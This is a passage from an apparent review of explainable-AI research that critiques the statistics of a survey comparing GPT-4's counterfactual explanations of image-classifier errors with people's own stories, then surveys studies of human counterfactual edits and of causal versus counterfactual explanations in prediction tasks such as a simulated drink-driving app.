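If participants have no preference between the two stories, the expected score is 50% when nobody chooses "similar", 66.7% when a third do, and 100% when everyone does, so no single percentage represents indifference.

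The researchers' test also supports the opposite conclusion. If the "similar" answers count in favour of participants' own stories, those stories were at least as convincing as the CFstories in 144 of 236 responses (61.0%), which is also significantly above 50% at the 1% level. Both results can be true because a tie makes each story "at least as convincing" as the other, but the researchers reported only the result that favours GPT-4.

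### Counting only the preferences

A simple remedy is to keep the ties separate. Food researchers face a similar problem when they ask people to choose between two products, and *Sensory Analysis and Consumer Research in New Meat Products Development* recommends offering a "no preference" option because it makes the results easier to interpret. Martens and colleagues offered such an option but then merged it with one of the preferences.

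The published percentages for the CFstories are detailed enough to recover the counts. The fifth column below gives the score, (1 + s)/2, that GPT-4 would have received if the participants with a preference had split evenly.

| Photograph | Preferred CFstory | Preferred own story | Similar | Score with an even split | Published score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighthouse | 12 | 12 | 12 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
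| Skateboarder | 25 | 4 | 12 | 64.6% | 90.2% |
| People on a vehicle | 13 | 18 | 11 | 63.1% | 57.1% |
| Aeroplanes | 14 | 12 | 11 | 64.9% | 67.6% |
| Remote control | 10 | 7 | 23 | 78.8% | 82.5% |
| Baseball | 18 | 5 | 17 | 71.3% | 87.5% |
| All six | 92 | 58 | 86 | 68.2% | 75.4% |

Of the 150 responses that expressed a preference, 92 (61.3%) favoured the CFstory. If the responses are independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 54% to 69%. So participants tended to prefer the CFstories, though less strongly than the 75.4% figure suggests. Exclusions probably didn't create this preference, because the 18 people the researchers removed for writing poor stories might have been especially ready to prefer GPT-4's.

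Nearly all of the preference comes from two photographs. For the skateboarder and the baseball player together, participants chose the CFstory 43 times and their own story 9 times. For the other four photographs, they chose each 49 times. This pattern is limited evidence, because any set of results looks less favourable without its two best. But both photographs show someone playing a sport, and in both CFstories GPT-4 compares that person's movements with those in another sport. Participants may have found such comparisons easy to accept.

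The researchers did not publish the same breakdown for the LLMstories. The 66.8% implies that participants preferred their own story in 85 responses, but the other 171 could be ties or preferences for GPT-4's story in any proportion. If ties were as common as with the CFstories, participants would have preferred the LLMstory in about 78 responses, close to the 85 for their own.

### Comparing the two conditions

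The conclusion that the counterfactual made GPT-4's stories more convincing depends on the difference between 75.4% and 66.8%, which the researchers did not test. The standard test for two proportions gives

z = (0.754 − 0.668) / √(0.709 × 0.291 × (1/236 + 1/256)) ≈ 2.1,

where 0.709 is the proportion for both groups combined. The two-sided p-value is about 0.035, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 0.7 to 16.6 percentage points. This is moderate evidence for a difference that could be substantial or almost nothing.

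The test treats the 492 responses as independent, although 82 people gave six each. Some people may have preferred their own writing whatever GPT-4 produced. How this affects the comparison depends on how the researchers assigned the conditions.

A paper on medical trials with patients from several hospitals, Vierron and Giraudeau (2009), in *Design effect in multicenter studies*, provides a useful formula. Patients at the same hospital tend to have similar outcomes, just as responses from one person tend to be similar. The design effect is the factor by which this similarity changes the variance of the estimated difference:

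design effect = 1 + (S − 1)ρ.

Here ρ is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people (or hospitals), and S measures how unevenly the conditions are distributed among them. Vierron and Giraudeau derived the formula for continuous outcomes, so it is only approximate for a yes-or-no outcome like this one.

If each person had stayed in one condition for all six photographs, S would be 6, and a ρ of 0.03 would be enough to raise the p-value above 0.05. A ρ of 0.1 would raise it to about 0.09. If each person had instead seen three photographs in each condition, S would be 0 and the comparison would become more precise. Someone who always preferred their own writing would lower GPT-4's score equally in both conditions, so the difference would not change.

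However, the survey software seems to have chosen the condition at random for each response, since the numbers of responses per photograph are uneven. In that case S would average about 1, and the similarity between one person's responses would make little difference to the test. The p-value of 0.035 therefore probably needs little correction for that similarity.

### Generalising from six photographs

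The survey covered only six photographs, with one CFstory for each. The scores for the CFstories range from 57.1% to 90.2%. With about 40 responses per photograph, chance alone would give the scores a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points if all six stories were equally convincing. The actual standard deviation is about 13. The stories therefore seem to differ in how convincing they are, and another six might have had a noticeably different average, however many people took part.

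Psychologists have long known about this problem. According to *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), they routinely show people a few examples of a category but seldom account for the sampling of those examples in their analysis. *How to Run Linear Mixed Effects Analysis for Pairwise Comparisons*, a statistics tutorial, explains that this matters when researchers want their conclusions to apply to all stimuli of the kind they presented. This is the case for Martens and colleagues, whose conclusions are about CFstories in general.

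A rough way to allow for it is to treat each photograph as a single observation. The average of the six scores is 75.3%, and the 95% confidence interval is

75.3 ± 2.57 × 13.3/√6,

or about 61% to 89%. The multiplier 2.57 is larger than the usual 1.96 because there are only six observations. Treating the 236 responses as independent, and the six photographs as the only ones of interest, would give a much narrower interval of 70% to 81%. The wider interval still excludes 50%, but it includes the 66.7% that random clicking would produce.

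This calculation has its own weaknesses. The same 82 people responded to all six photographs, and averaging by photograph ignores the differences between people. *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI*, on the same problem in brain imaging, explains that even separate analyses by person and by stimulus cannot replace one model that includes both sources of variation. Fitting such a model would require the individual responses. The photographs may not be a random sample, since the researchers don't say how they chose these six from the classifier's errors. Four of the six also have the same counterfactual, "person", so the survey provides little evidence about other kinds of region.

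Each photograph also had only one CFstory, so a high score could be due to the photograph or to the sentence GPT-4 wrote about it. The researchers used GPT-4's first response, and a second might have scored higher or lower.

The researchers published only total results for the LLMstories, so we can't calculate even roughly how the difference between CFstories and LLMstories varied by photograph. If the CFstories' advantage varied between photographs as much as their score did, an average advantage of 8.6 points across six photographs would not be distinguishable from zero.

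### The other story in the comparison

The difference would still be hard to interpret with more photographs, because participants compared the CFstory with a story by someone who knew the counterfactual, and the LLMstory with a story by someone who presumably did not. GPT-4's score could therefore be higher because its story was better or because the participant's story was worse.

The aeroplanes labelled "goose" show how this could happen. The researchers listed the main ideas in the stories of participants who preferred their own. Without the counterfactual, these were the aeroplanes' flock-like formation, size and colour. With it, participants still mentioned the formation, but they also wrote that the sky was blue, looked distant or resembled water. A story about aeroplanes that look like a flock of geese is probably more convincing than one about a sky that looks like water. If so,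 telling people about the sky could have weakened their stories and raised GPT-4's score, even if the CFstory was no more convincing than the LLMstory.

The effect could also go the other way. Participants who knew that the cloud mattered could write about smoke or gases from a missile, which doesn't appear in the list for participants without the counterfactual. That might have made their stories more convincing and the CFstory task harder.

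The counterfactual may also have made the two stories more alike. GPT-4 and the participant both had to explain the same region, so they were more likely to think of the same reason, and every "similar" answer counted in GPT-4's favor. For the remote control, both had to explain why a person might lead to the label "blow dryer", and 57.5% of participants found the stories similar.

How much this contributed overall depends on the missing breakdown for the LLMstories. If participants without the counterfactual answered "similar" in only 36 of their 256 responses, they would have preferred the LLMstory in 135 and their own in 85. GPT-4's share of the responses that stated a preference would again be about 61%, and the whole difference between the two conditions would come from ties. There is no particular reason to think the number was 36, but the published results don't rule it out.

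The counterfactual may also have affected how participants judged GPT-4's story. Before reading the CFstory about the lighthouse, they had read that the model made its mistake because of the cloud. A story about the cloud agreed with this, and a story about anything else would have seemed irrelevant. Participants who read the LLMstory had no such statement to compare it with. Because only people who had seen the counterfactual read CFstories, we can't separate the effect of the story from the effect of this information. Nobody compared a CFstory directly with an LLMstory either, so we don't know which one people would choose.

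### Accuracy and speed

The published 79.7% accuracy of participants' stories appears to come entirely from people who had just read the counterfactual, so it measures how often they repeated it. The CFstories' 100% also measures repetition, and it comes from six stories by a model whose prompt asked it to explain the region.

The comparison is a reasonable test of following instructions, since GPT-4 and the participants had the same information. Martens and colleagues describe the result more cautiously in the revised version. They report how often the stories included the counterfactual and no longer claim a 20% improvement in accuracy.

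The word lists are unreliable even as a measure of repetition. The researchers accepted "leg" for the skateboarder but not "hand" for the remote control. For the baseball photograph, they accepted "man" but not "player" or "goalkeeper", although their summary lists goalkeepers among participants' ideas. Someone who wrote that the player was kneeling like a goalkeeper would have failed, despite basing the whole story on the person. This may partly explain why the remote control and the baseball photograph have two of the three lowest scores.

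Whether GPT-4's LLMstories pass when the lists are applied depends heavily on their wording. The LLMstory about the skateboarder mentions "the skateboarder's body position", and the one about the rickshaw mentions "two individuals". Both refer to people, but they fail because neither contains an accepted word. Only the LLMstory about the aeroplanes passes, because it describes "flying objects in the sky". However, the reason it gives is the objects' formation and silhouette, and it mentions the sky only as their location.

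It would be more informative to know how often participants without the counterfactual identified the right region for themselves. The researchers collected 256 stories from which they could have calculated this, but they did not report it. Their lists of main ideas give only a hint. Among participants without the counterfactual who preferred their own story, the lists include people for all four photographs where the counterfactual was "person", but not clouds for the lighthouse or sky for the aeroplanes. This may only show that participants tend to write about people. Someone who writes about the skateboarder's balance has not necessarily worked out anything about the classifier, since the skateboarder is the most obvious thing in the photograph.

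The gain in speed is also a weaker result than the researchers suggest. Reading a sentence is faster than writing one, whether or not the sentence is true, so the difference between 68 and 5 seconds is poor evidence of faster understanding. Both averages include the 256 responses to LLMstories, so more than half of the responses behind the gain were to stories the researchers consider much less accurate. The abstract of the journal version by Martens and colleagues no longer mentions speed.

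### "This cloud"

The words "this cloud" in the appendix's example question leave some doubt about whether participants without the counterfactual really lacked it.

The results suggest that the words are only a copying error. People who had read a question about a cloud would presumably have written about clouds, but the researchers' list for the lighthouse without the counterfactual contains the tower's orientation, shape and colour, and an antenna. The list for participants who saw the counterfactual includes clouds. This isn't conclusive, because both lists cover only people who preferred their own story.

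If the survey did contain the mistake, it would have put the LLMstory at a disadvantage. Participants would have explained the cloud, as the question asked, and then read a story about the tower in which GPT-4 left out the cloud. Some would have rejected the story for that reason, which would have made the CFstories look better by comparison.

If the mistake affected only the lighthouse question, it could hardly explain the whole difference between the conditions. The LLMstories needed about 22 more favourable responses to match the CFstories' 75.4%, so the mistake would have to have changed the answers of nearly half of the 46 people who saw it. But if the questions for the other five photographs also named the region, the comparison between the conditions would have little value.

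### What survives

The best-supported result is that participants with a preference chose the CFstory over their own story about three times in five, though this result is due mainly to two photographs. The evidence that CFstories did better than LLMstories is weaker, and even if the difference is real, it may have come from the participants' stories or from ties. The survey supports the conclusion that CFstories are modestly more convincing.

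The survey did not measure whether anyone recognised the classifier's reasons. None of the three answers was correct or incorrect, and participants had no way to check a story against the classifier. If the researchers had named the wrong region for the lighthouse, participants would have read that this region caused the error, and GPT-4's story about it would have agreed. They might have found that story just as convincing.

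## How people explain a classifier's mistakes when left to themselves

Participants in the CFstories survey wrote 492 stories, which Martens and colleagues used mainly for comparison with GPT-4's. What people write or draw about a mistake also shows which features they notice and what sort of reason they look for, though it may show very little about the classifier.

### Redrawing a misclassified image

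Delaney, Pakrashi and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Explanations for Misclassified Images*, asked people to draw counterfactuals by editing misclassified images so that a classifier would label them correctly. The researchers compared these edits with the ones four algorithms made to the same images.

Most of the images came from MNIST, a collection of 70,000 handwritten digits. The researchers trained a neural network that labelled 98.93% of the test digits correctly and picked 50 at random from the 107 it got wrong. For a smaller pilot, they used QuickDraw, a collection of doodles, each made within a 20-second limit. A network trained on five kinds of doodle (bicycles, giraffes, helicopters, mushrooms and pizzas) got 97.02% right, and the researchers used 30 of its 447 mistakes.

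Forty-two computer science students at University College Dublin edited the digits, and five edited the doodles. The screen showed each image with its wrong label and its correct one, for example a 5 that the program had labelled 3. Students used a pen and an eraser to change the image "to help the program correctly label the image as a 5". Half of the 42 were told to make only the smallest changes needed. As the researchers describe the procedure, students could not test their edits on the program.

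The simplest of the four algorithms, Min-Edit, follows the method of Wachter and colleagues. It looks for the image x′ that minimises

(p_t(x′) − p\*)² + λ · Σ|x_i − x′_i|,

where p_t(x′) is the classifier's score for the correct label t, p\* is the score to aim for, and x_i is the brightness of pixel i. The squared term pushes the image towards the correct label, the sum keeps it close to the original, and λ sets the balance between them. Two other algorithms, CEM-PN and VLK, also favour images that resemble the training data, and VLK favours images close to typical members of the correct class. The fourth, Revise, searches among images that a generative model can produce.

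The researchers measured the size of each edit in two standard ways:

L1 = Σ|x_i − x′_i|

L2 = √(Σ(x_i − x′_i)²)

L1 adds up all the change, while L2 gives more weight to large changes in single pixels. On the scale used for the digits, fully inking one blank pixel gives 1 on both measures. Shading 20 pixels by 0.05 each also gives an L1 of 1, but an L2 of about 0.22.

On the digits, people made significantly larger edits than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK by both L1 and L2 (p < 0.001). Revise made larger edits than people by L1, but the two did not differ reliably by L2, which is what one would expect if Revise made slight changes all over the image.

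The researchers plot the average distances and report an analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them. For the digits, they report F(4,45) = 331.81 for L1 and F(4,45) = 314.14 for L2. For the doodles, they report F(3,26) = 107.03 for L1 and F(3,26) = 123.62 for L2. The 45 within-group degrees of freedom for the digits are odd, because a one-way analysis of 50 images with five distances each should give 245. The exact values may therefore be wrong, but the differences are probably large enough that the conclusion still holds.

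Before comparing people with algorithms, the researchers averaged all 42 students' versions of each digit into one image. If anything, this makes people's edits look smaller than they were, because the distance from the original to the averaged image can't exceed the average distance from the original to the students' individual versions.

The students with the stricter instruction made smaller edits than the others, but still larger ones than Min-Edit, CEM-PN and VLK. This is unsurprising, because the smallest change that flips a label depends on the classifier's decision boundary, the border between the images it labels 3 and those it labels 5, and the students had no way to find it. They could only look for the smallest change that made the digit look like a 5 to them. The pen may also explain some of the difference, since it is poorly suited to the faint shading that an algorithm can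 apply to single pixels.

### A better 5

People tended to draw a good example of the correct class rather than stop at the decision boundary. They added rotor blades to a helicopter that the classifier had labelled "mushroom", and they finished an unfinished pizza that it had given the same label. For the helicopter, the algorithms that found an answer changed a few pixels imperceptibly. People also added ink more often than they erased it.

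To test this more formally, the researchers selected prototypes, which are highly typical members of each class. They measured how close each edited image was to the prototypes by comparing how the network would change if it trained on one or the other. For both digits and doodles, people's images were closer to the prototypes of the correct class than any algorithm's were.

Two of their other measures appear below. The score for the correct label is an average over many runs of the classifier, each with random parts of the network switched off. Substitutability is how well a simple classifier performs when trained only on the edited images. For the digits, a score of 100% would match the accuracy from 50 prototypes.

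| Who made the edit | Score for correct label: digits | Score for correct label: doodles | Substitutability: digits | Substitutability: doodles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Min-Edit | 0.62 | 0.34 | 42.72% | 41.29% |
| CEM-PN | 0.59 | 0.19 | 43.17% | 41.46% |
| VLK | 0.66 | 0.31 | 49.25% | 45.85% |
| Revise | 0.33 | 0.16 | 45.76% | 49.42% |
| People | 0.94 | 0.71 | 50.05% | 55.98% |

People come out ahead in every column, but their lead over VLK in substitutability for the digits is less than one percentage point. Revise beat people on another measure, how well an image fits among its neighbours in the data, scoring 0.32 for the digits against their 0.06. Averaging 42 drawings may have helped people, because it smooths out individual quirks, and each algorithm had only one image per digit. The doodle results come from five people.

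The scores for the correct label suggest that people's edits usually worked. But a successful edit is weak evidence about why the classifier made the mistake. If someone redraws a sloppy 5 as a neat one, almost any competent classifier will label it correctly, whatever caused the original mistake. Such an edit meets Vermeire and Martens's condition that the label must change, but probably not their condition that no smaller part of the edit would have been enough. If a student closed a gap, straightened the top bar and lengthened the curve, any one of these changes might have flipped the label, and the student would have had no way to know which.

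People correct the picture as they understand it, so they draw much the same neat 5 whichever classifier made the mistake. The drawing therefore also can't be used to identify what is peculiar to this classifier. An edit near the decision boundary depends closely on the particular classifier, but a person may not be able to see it.

Delaney and colleagues call the human edits the "ground truth" for judging the algorithms. This is reasonable for studying which counterfactuals people produce, but the edits are not ground truth about the classifier. The researchers also write that people prefer counterfactuals close to prototypes, although nobody in the study chose between explanations. Someone who draws large edits might still find a small one more informative.

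The instruction may also explain part of the result. Students had to help the program, and the obvious way to help it recognise a 5 is to give it a clear 5. Delaney and colleagues seem to have come to a related view. In the abstract of the published paper, reprinted in 2024, they now account for the difference between people and algorithms with an analysis of "explanation goals".

The tendency to add things matters for the CFstories experiment, where every counterfactual came from blurring something already in the photograph. In one photograph, the lighthouse apparently lay on its side. Someone asked to fix that photograph would probably turn the lighthouse upright or make its lamp clearer, and might never think of removing a cloud.

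### Causes and alternatives

The editing task required people to think about alternatives, but without being asked, they tend to think more about causes. In *Features of Explainability*, Warren, Keane and Byrne (2022) cite earlier psychological work, co-authored by Byrne, which found that people reflecting on an imagined bad event produce twice as many causal explanations as counterfactual thoughts.

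In the original research, 248 students imagined moving to a new town and trying to make friends, then wrote a diary entry about it. The instructions didn't mention causes or alternatives. Raters counted a thought as causal if it tried to explain the outcome, such as having no friends because one had missed a party. They counted a thought as counterfactual if it changed an event in a way that would have changed the outcome, such as wishing one had gone. The diaries contained 402 causal thoughts and 197 counterfactual ones.

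The ratio of two seems to cover all the students, including about half who read a version in which the move went well. For the bad outcomes alone, students averaged 1.91 causal and 1.22 counterfactual thoughts, a ratio of about 1.6. When the bad outcome followed from the person's own decisions, the two kinds of thought were about equally common, but when it followed from circumstances outside their control, there were about 2.5 causal thoughts for every counterfactual one. Unexpected outcomes led to more causal thoughts than expected ones, but not to more counterfactual thoughts.

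A classifier's error is often unexpected, and survey participants who see it had no control over it. If the same pattern holds, they will mostly explain the error by offering causes. It may not hold, since the students knew a lot about the events in the story and survey participants know almost nothing about the classifier.

The two kinds of thought were also about different events. Among the counterfactual thoughts, 68% changed something that had stood in the way of making friends, such as skipping the party, while only 14% of the causal thoughts were about such events. About half of the causal thoughts concerned general factors, such as luck or the person's character, compared with 14% of the counterfactual ones.

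People seem to come up with different explanations when asked why a classifier made a mistake than when asked what would have changed its label. Someone might answer the first question by saying that the classifier chose "missile" because the lighthouse is long and thin, and the second by saying that the lighthouse should have been upright. If participants' stories leave out the feature in a counterfactual explanation, part of the reason may be that they are answering a different question.

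### What people want to know after a surprise

The explanation a person volunteers may also differ from the one they would like to receive. Riveiro and Thill (2022), in *The challenges of providing explanations of AI systems*, studied this with an automated text classifier. They asked participants which explanation they would prefer in various scenarios. One group chose from a list, and the other answered in their own words.

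When the classifier's output matched their expectations, most participants wanted no explanation. Those who did want one preferred a causal explanation, which identifies the input features that led to the output. When the output did not match, Riveiro and Thill found less agreement among participants choosing from a list, while those answering in free text slightly favoured a mechanistic explanation, which describes how the system's internal workings led to the output.

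This is a problem for counterfactual explanations of errors. As Wachter and colleagues acknowledge, a counterfactual does not describe a model's internal logic, so it leaves out what at least some surprised users want to know. A story can appear to explain that logic, as the CFstory about the aeroplanes does with its claim about blue skies and flying birds, but the researchers did not test that part of the story.

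The preference for mechanisms was slight and appeared in only one of the two formats. Riveiro and Thill think this difference suggests that results in this area are sensitive to the experimental setup. A list shows participants kinds of explanation they might not have thought of, whereas free-text answers depend on what participants think of and how researchers interpret what they write. Neither format shows whether the explanation people ask for would help them understand the classifier.

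### Asking for a plausible story

Martens and colleagues asked participants for "a plausible story" about why part of the photograph may have led to the wrong label. A participant could have fully followed this instruction by inventing a persuasive reason they didn't believe. If asked what actually caused the error, the participant could reasonably have given two possible causes or said they couldn't tell from the photograph alone. A plausible story of one or two sentences leaves little room for such answers.

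The instruction also affects which answers look like failures. The people Martens and colleagues removed included some who wrote only that the model was wrong and some who explained how AI models work in general. But someone who has no idea of the cause may honestly answer that the model was just wrong, and a general account of how classifiers learn is close to the mechanistic explanation some of Riveiro and Thill's participants wanted. Removing these people made sense for a contest between stories, but it would make less sense in a study of what people believe about a classifier's errors.

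Asking participants for the true cause would not teach them anything more about the classifier, and many would probably write the same explanation with a "perhaps" in front of it. But it would let researchers distinguish people who believe their explanation from people who are only being inventive, especially if they also asked how confident each person was.

Careful wording can at least prevent some misunderstandings. *iFlip* (2026) includes a reminder in its guidelines for a user study of counterfactuals for text classifiers that a change in prediction means a change in the model's label, not the correct label. The reminder seems worthwhile because people readily think about the correct label instead.

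The same guidelines define a counterfactual as the smallest change that would produce a different prediction. The Dublin students did not draw the smallest change, even when asked for small ones. Under the guidelines, participants then rate, among other things, whether the changed text contains enough information to support the new label. They have to judge this from their own understanding of the text, so the rating mostly reflects whether the label makes sense to them.

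### What free text can reveal

Free-text answers need coding, which means sorting them into categories before counting them. A careful coder can usually identify which features a person mentioned and whether the person offered a cause or an alternative, and can also record doubt or a claim about the model's training. Coding gives more information than the keyword lists that Martens and colleagues used.

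Coding takes judgement, however. In the diary research, two raters initially agreed on 90% of the counterfactual thoughts but only 79% of the causal ones, and settled the rest by discussion. Causal claims may be harder to identify because people often leave out the word "because". For example, "It's long and it's in the sky" could explain the label "missile" or just describe the photograph.

Even perfect coding of the explanations would capture only what participants wrote. If 30 out of 40 people blame the shape of the tower, researchers learn that the shape is the obvious explanation, but not whether it affected the classifier. If the instructions asked only for a plausible explanation, researchers may not even learn whether those 30 people believe the one they gave.

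Drawings are easier to test than sentences because researchers can run the classifier on an edited image. Delaney and colleagues recorded the students' strokes as well as the final images, so one could undo the strokes one at a time to see which of them the new label depended on. To test a sentence such as "the cloud looks like smoke", researchers would first have to turn it into an edit, and they might reasonably choose different ones.

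### Using people's explanations in design

One could reply that people's own explanations can be useful even when they are wrong about the classifier, because designers can learn from them which explanations people can follow, which they can't learn from the classifier. Delaney and colleagues point out that researchers have proposed over 100 counterfactual methods, mostly based on intuitions about what people find plausible, but have tested only about 7% of them on users. In the helicopter example, people can understand a missing rotor blade but can't learn much from a change to a few pixels that they can't see.

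There is some evidence that typical examples help. Delaney and colleagues describe an experiment by Cai, Jongejan and Holbrook (2019) in which 1,150 people drew common objects for a classifier to identify. When the classifier got a drawing wrong, seeing other drawings from the same class improved people's ratings of how well they understood the system, but seeing similar drawings from other classes did not. These ratings may reflect only a feeling of understanding, but they fit the students' habit of drawing typical members of a class.

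People's explanations also show what users are likely to assume unless told otherwise. If most people blame the tower for the label "missile", an explanation that mentions only the cloud will leave many of them still blaming the tower. It would be better to also test whether the tower affected the label and report the result.

This supports collecting human explanations, but not using them to decide whether a machine's explanation is correct. An algorithm that closely imitated people would recommend rotor blades for every mislabelled helicopter, even one that the classifier got wrong because of a stray mark in the corner. It would be safer for designers to collect the parts that people mention or draw, turn each into an edit, test the edits on the classifier, and keep those that change the label. If none does, the classifier may have depended on several parts at once or on something nobody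 thought of, and designers should tell users so.

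## Counterfactual and causal explanations tested by prediction

Researchers can't tell whether the explanations people write for an error are right without running further tests on the classifier. Predictions are easier to check. Researchers can give different groups differently worded explanations of the same decisions, ask everyone what the system will decide in new cases, and count the correct answers. The main experiments of this kind use tables of facts or simple games instead of photographs, so the researchers know exactly what the system responds to.

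### A drink-driving app

Warren and colleagues showed 127 people a simulated app called SafeLimit, which decides whether someone is over the legal alcohol limit for driving. It applies the Widmark equation, a common approximation, to five features: units of alcohol, body weight, duration of drinking, gender, and whether the stomach is full or empty.

In the training phase, participants saw the details of 40 people and judged whether each was over the limit. After each answer, they saw the app's decision and a sentence that depended on their group. For example, after judging Sarah, who had drunk 4 units, the counterfactual group read that she would have been under the limit if she had drunk 3 units instead. The causal group read that she was over the limit because she drank 4 units, and the control group read only that she was over the limit. In the testing phase, all participants judged 40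 new people without feedback or explanations. Half of the cases were over the limit, so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

Participants then rated their satisfaction with the explanations and their trust in the app on two eight-item scales, each scored from 8 to 40.

| Group | Correct predictions, both phases | Satisfaction | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual (41 people) | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
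| Causal (43 people) | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Control (43 people) | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

The counterfactual group predicted significantly better than the control group (p = 0.003), but answered only about four more questions correctly out of 80. The causal group did not differ significantly from either group. Based on the published means and standard deviations, the 95% confidence interval for the counterfactual group's advantage over the causal group is about −1.5 to 6 percentage points, which is compatible with no advantage or a modest one. Warren and colleagues also report a significant trend in the order counterfactual, causal, control. This doesn't establish that counterfactual explanations improve prediction more than causal ones, because a trend test across three groups can be significant due to the difference between the first and last.

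The effect of the explanations did not differ reliably between the two phases. This is slightly puzzling, because participants in the training phase answered each question before reading its explanation, so an explanation could help only with later cases and one would expect the benefit to build up. It may have built up quickly. The counterfactual group may also have known a little more about alcohol limits to begin with, but the researchers did not test participants before the first explanations, so they could not check this.

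### Why gender was the easiest feature

Warren and colleagues also compared categorical features (gender and stomach fullness) with continuous ones (units, weight and duration). Each test question directed participants to one feature, for example by asking for a judgement "given this person's WEIGHT". Participants were most accurate on gender. They improved from the training phase to the testing phase on both categorical features but not on the continuous ones, whichever explanations they had read.

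The researchers conclude that people find categorical features easier to understand, probably because these features have only two values. They recommend that methods for generating counterfactuals favour these features where possible.

Another reason may be how the cases were chosen. A case counted as a gender case only if switching the person's gender changed the app's decision. For the same amount of alcohol, the Widmark equation gives women a higher blood alcohol level than men. A woman under the limit would still have been under it as a man, so every woman in the gender cases must have been over the limit and, by the same logic, every man under it. Someone who noticed this pattern could answer all the gender questions correctly without looking at how much anyone had drunk. The same reasoning applies to empty and full stomachs, but no equally simple rule was available for weight or duration,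 which had 36 and 60 different values in the materials.

Participants clearly didn't all notice the pattern, but even a vague sense of it would have raised their scores on these features. If some participants had that sense, the improvement partly reflects learning about the test questions. Someone who used the rule outside the experiment would expect every woman to be over the limit, even after a single glass of wine.

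### Where liking and accuracy part

The counterfactual group reported significantly higher satisfaction (p = 0.002) and trust (p < 0.001) than the causal group. The differences were fairly large, at 0.76 and 0.88 standard deviations. The two groups' accuracy differed by only about a quarter of a standard deviation, which could easily be due to chance.

Warren and colleagues call this a dissociation between subjective and objective measures. They worry that an explanation could make people feel better about a system without helping them understand it. Their data are suggestive but not decisive, since the confidence intervals for the two kinds of difference overlap. The control group's ratings are perhaps more informative. Its members saw an "explanation" that only repeated the decision, yet their satisfaction did not differ reliably from that of either other group. On average they were, if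 anything, more satisfied than the people who had learned which feature mattered.

### What each wording lets a reader infer

The counterfactual group also had more information than the causal group. To see how much difference wording can make, suppose a lender's system refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £28,000. A causal explanation could be "denied because income is below £30,000", and a counterfactual one could be "approved if income had been £31,000". The table shows what a reader could infer about applicants who differ from this one only in income.

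| Income | "Denied because income is below £30,000" | "Approved if income had been £31,000" |
|---|---|---|
| £27,000 | Denied | Probably denied |
| £29,000 | Denied | Unclear |
| £30,500 | Probably approved | Unclear |
| £31,000 | Probably approved | Approved |
| £40,000 | Probably approved | Probably approved |

The causal explanation states the threshold, so it determines the outcome of every case below £30,000. Cases above that are less certain, because the applicant might also have had debts that would have led to a refusal anyway. The counterfactual explanation determines the outcome at £31,000, taking any debts into account, but shows only that the threshold is between £28,000 and £31,000. The other predictions in its column assume that a higher income never counts against anyone.

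Which explanation appears better therefore depends on the test. Readers of the causal explanation will do better if the researchers ask about an applicant with £29,000, while readers of the counterfactual will have a better basis for their answer if the question is about £31,000. Neither result would show whether people reason better with "if" or with "because".

The causal explanations in the SafeLimit experiment were weaker than the one in this example. They correspond to "denied because income is £28,000", which identifies the feature but gives no threshold. The counterfactual about Sarah gave participants a second solved case, in which a woman with the same weight, drinking time and full stomach had drunk 3 units and was under the limit. Over the training phase, the counterfactual group effectively saw the app's decisions on 80 cases, while the other groups saw 40. Warren and colleagues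 recognise this difference when they discuss the low ratings for causal explanations, which did not suggest an alternative value as the counterfactual ones did.

If the counterfactual group did better because of the extra cases, its advantage should have been largest on continuous features, where it is hard to guess which value would change the decision. A binary feature, such as a full or empty stomach, has only one alternative. Warren and colleagues found no reliable sign that the effect of the explanations varied by feature (p = 0.335), but with about 40 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a difference.

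A fairer comparison would give both groups the same facts. The causal group could read that Sarah was over the limit because she drank 4 units rather than 3. That explanation is still causal, but a reader can infer from it everything the counterfactual contains.

### Informational parity

Kölmel, Becker and colleagues, in *Counterfactual explanations with varying parameter control*, call this requirement informational parity and discuss it for interactive explanations, which let users adjust what they see. In earlier experiments, people with interactive explanations sometimes understood a system better than people with fixed ones, but they could also get more information about it, which may explain the gain better than the interaction does.

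To separate the two, the researchers ran a laboratory study with 64 technical and engineering students at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) in Germany, published in 2026. A classifier gave each case one of two labels. Each case had five features, called A to E, but only A, B and C affected the label. The abstract names kept participants from relying on outside knowledge. Participants had 30 minutes to explore ten cases and could request counterfactuals, ten at a time, as often as they liked. One group always received counterfactuals generated with the same settings, while the computer varied the settings at random for a second group. The third group could choose which features the counterfactuals should change or leave alone.

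Afterwards, participants identified the features that mattered, predicted the labels of new cases, and said which change would reverse a label. Average scores out of ten were 7.7 for both the fixed-settings and random-settings groups, and 7.4 for the group that controlled the settings. The group with control explored the most but reported the most frustration and mental effort. Participants with fixed settings were the most likely to say they understood how the algorithm worked, although their scores were no better.

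All three groups received counterfactual explanations, so the study can't show whether these are better than causal ones. It does show that an apparent benefit can shrink when researchers control the information participants can get. But with about 21 people in each group, it is hard to rule out a true difference of a point between fixed and user-controlled settings. The information was also not fully matched across groups. All participants could request as many counterfactuals as they wanted, but repeated requests under fixed settings presumably produced much the same ones, while changing the settings revealed other features.

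Kölmel and colleagues also mention an experiment by Bove and colleagues (2023), in which people who explored several counterfactuals for a loan decision understood it better and were more satisfied than people who saw only one. Both groups had explanations of the same form, so the amount of information is the more likely cause.

### The same cases in an unfamiliar subject

Another drawback of SafeLimit is that most people can predict many of the app's decisions without learning anything from it, because they already know that drinking more, or drinking on an empty stomach, makes a driver more likely to be over the limit. *Explanations and Familiarity in XAI*, Celar's thesis supervised by Byrne, compared this familiar subject with an unfamiliar one.

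Participants in the unfamiliar condition used ChemSafe, an app that decides whether a chemical is safe to handle. Its cases were the same as SafeLimit's but had new labels. For example, the units of alcohol became a pH value, and the full or empty stomach became one of two technical ratings. Participants had little idea what to expect, although the underlying pattern was identical.

The explanations were also more evenly matched than in the earlier experiment because they contained no numbers. In one case, the counterfactual explanation was that a woman would have been over the limit if she had drunk more units, and the causal explanation was that she was under it because she drank few. Both link drinking more units to being over the limit, and neither gives a threshold.

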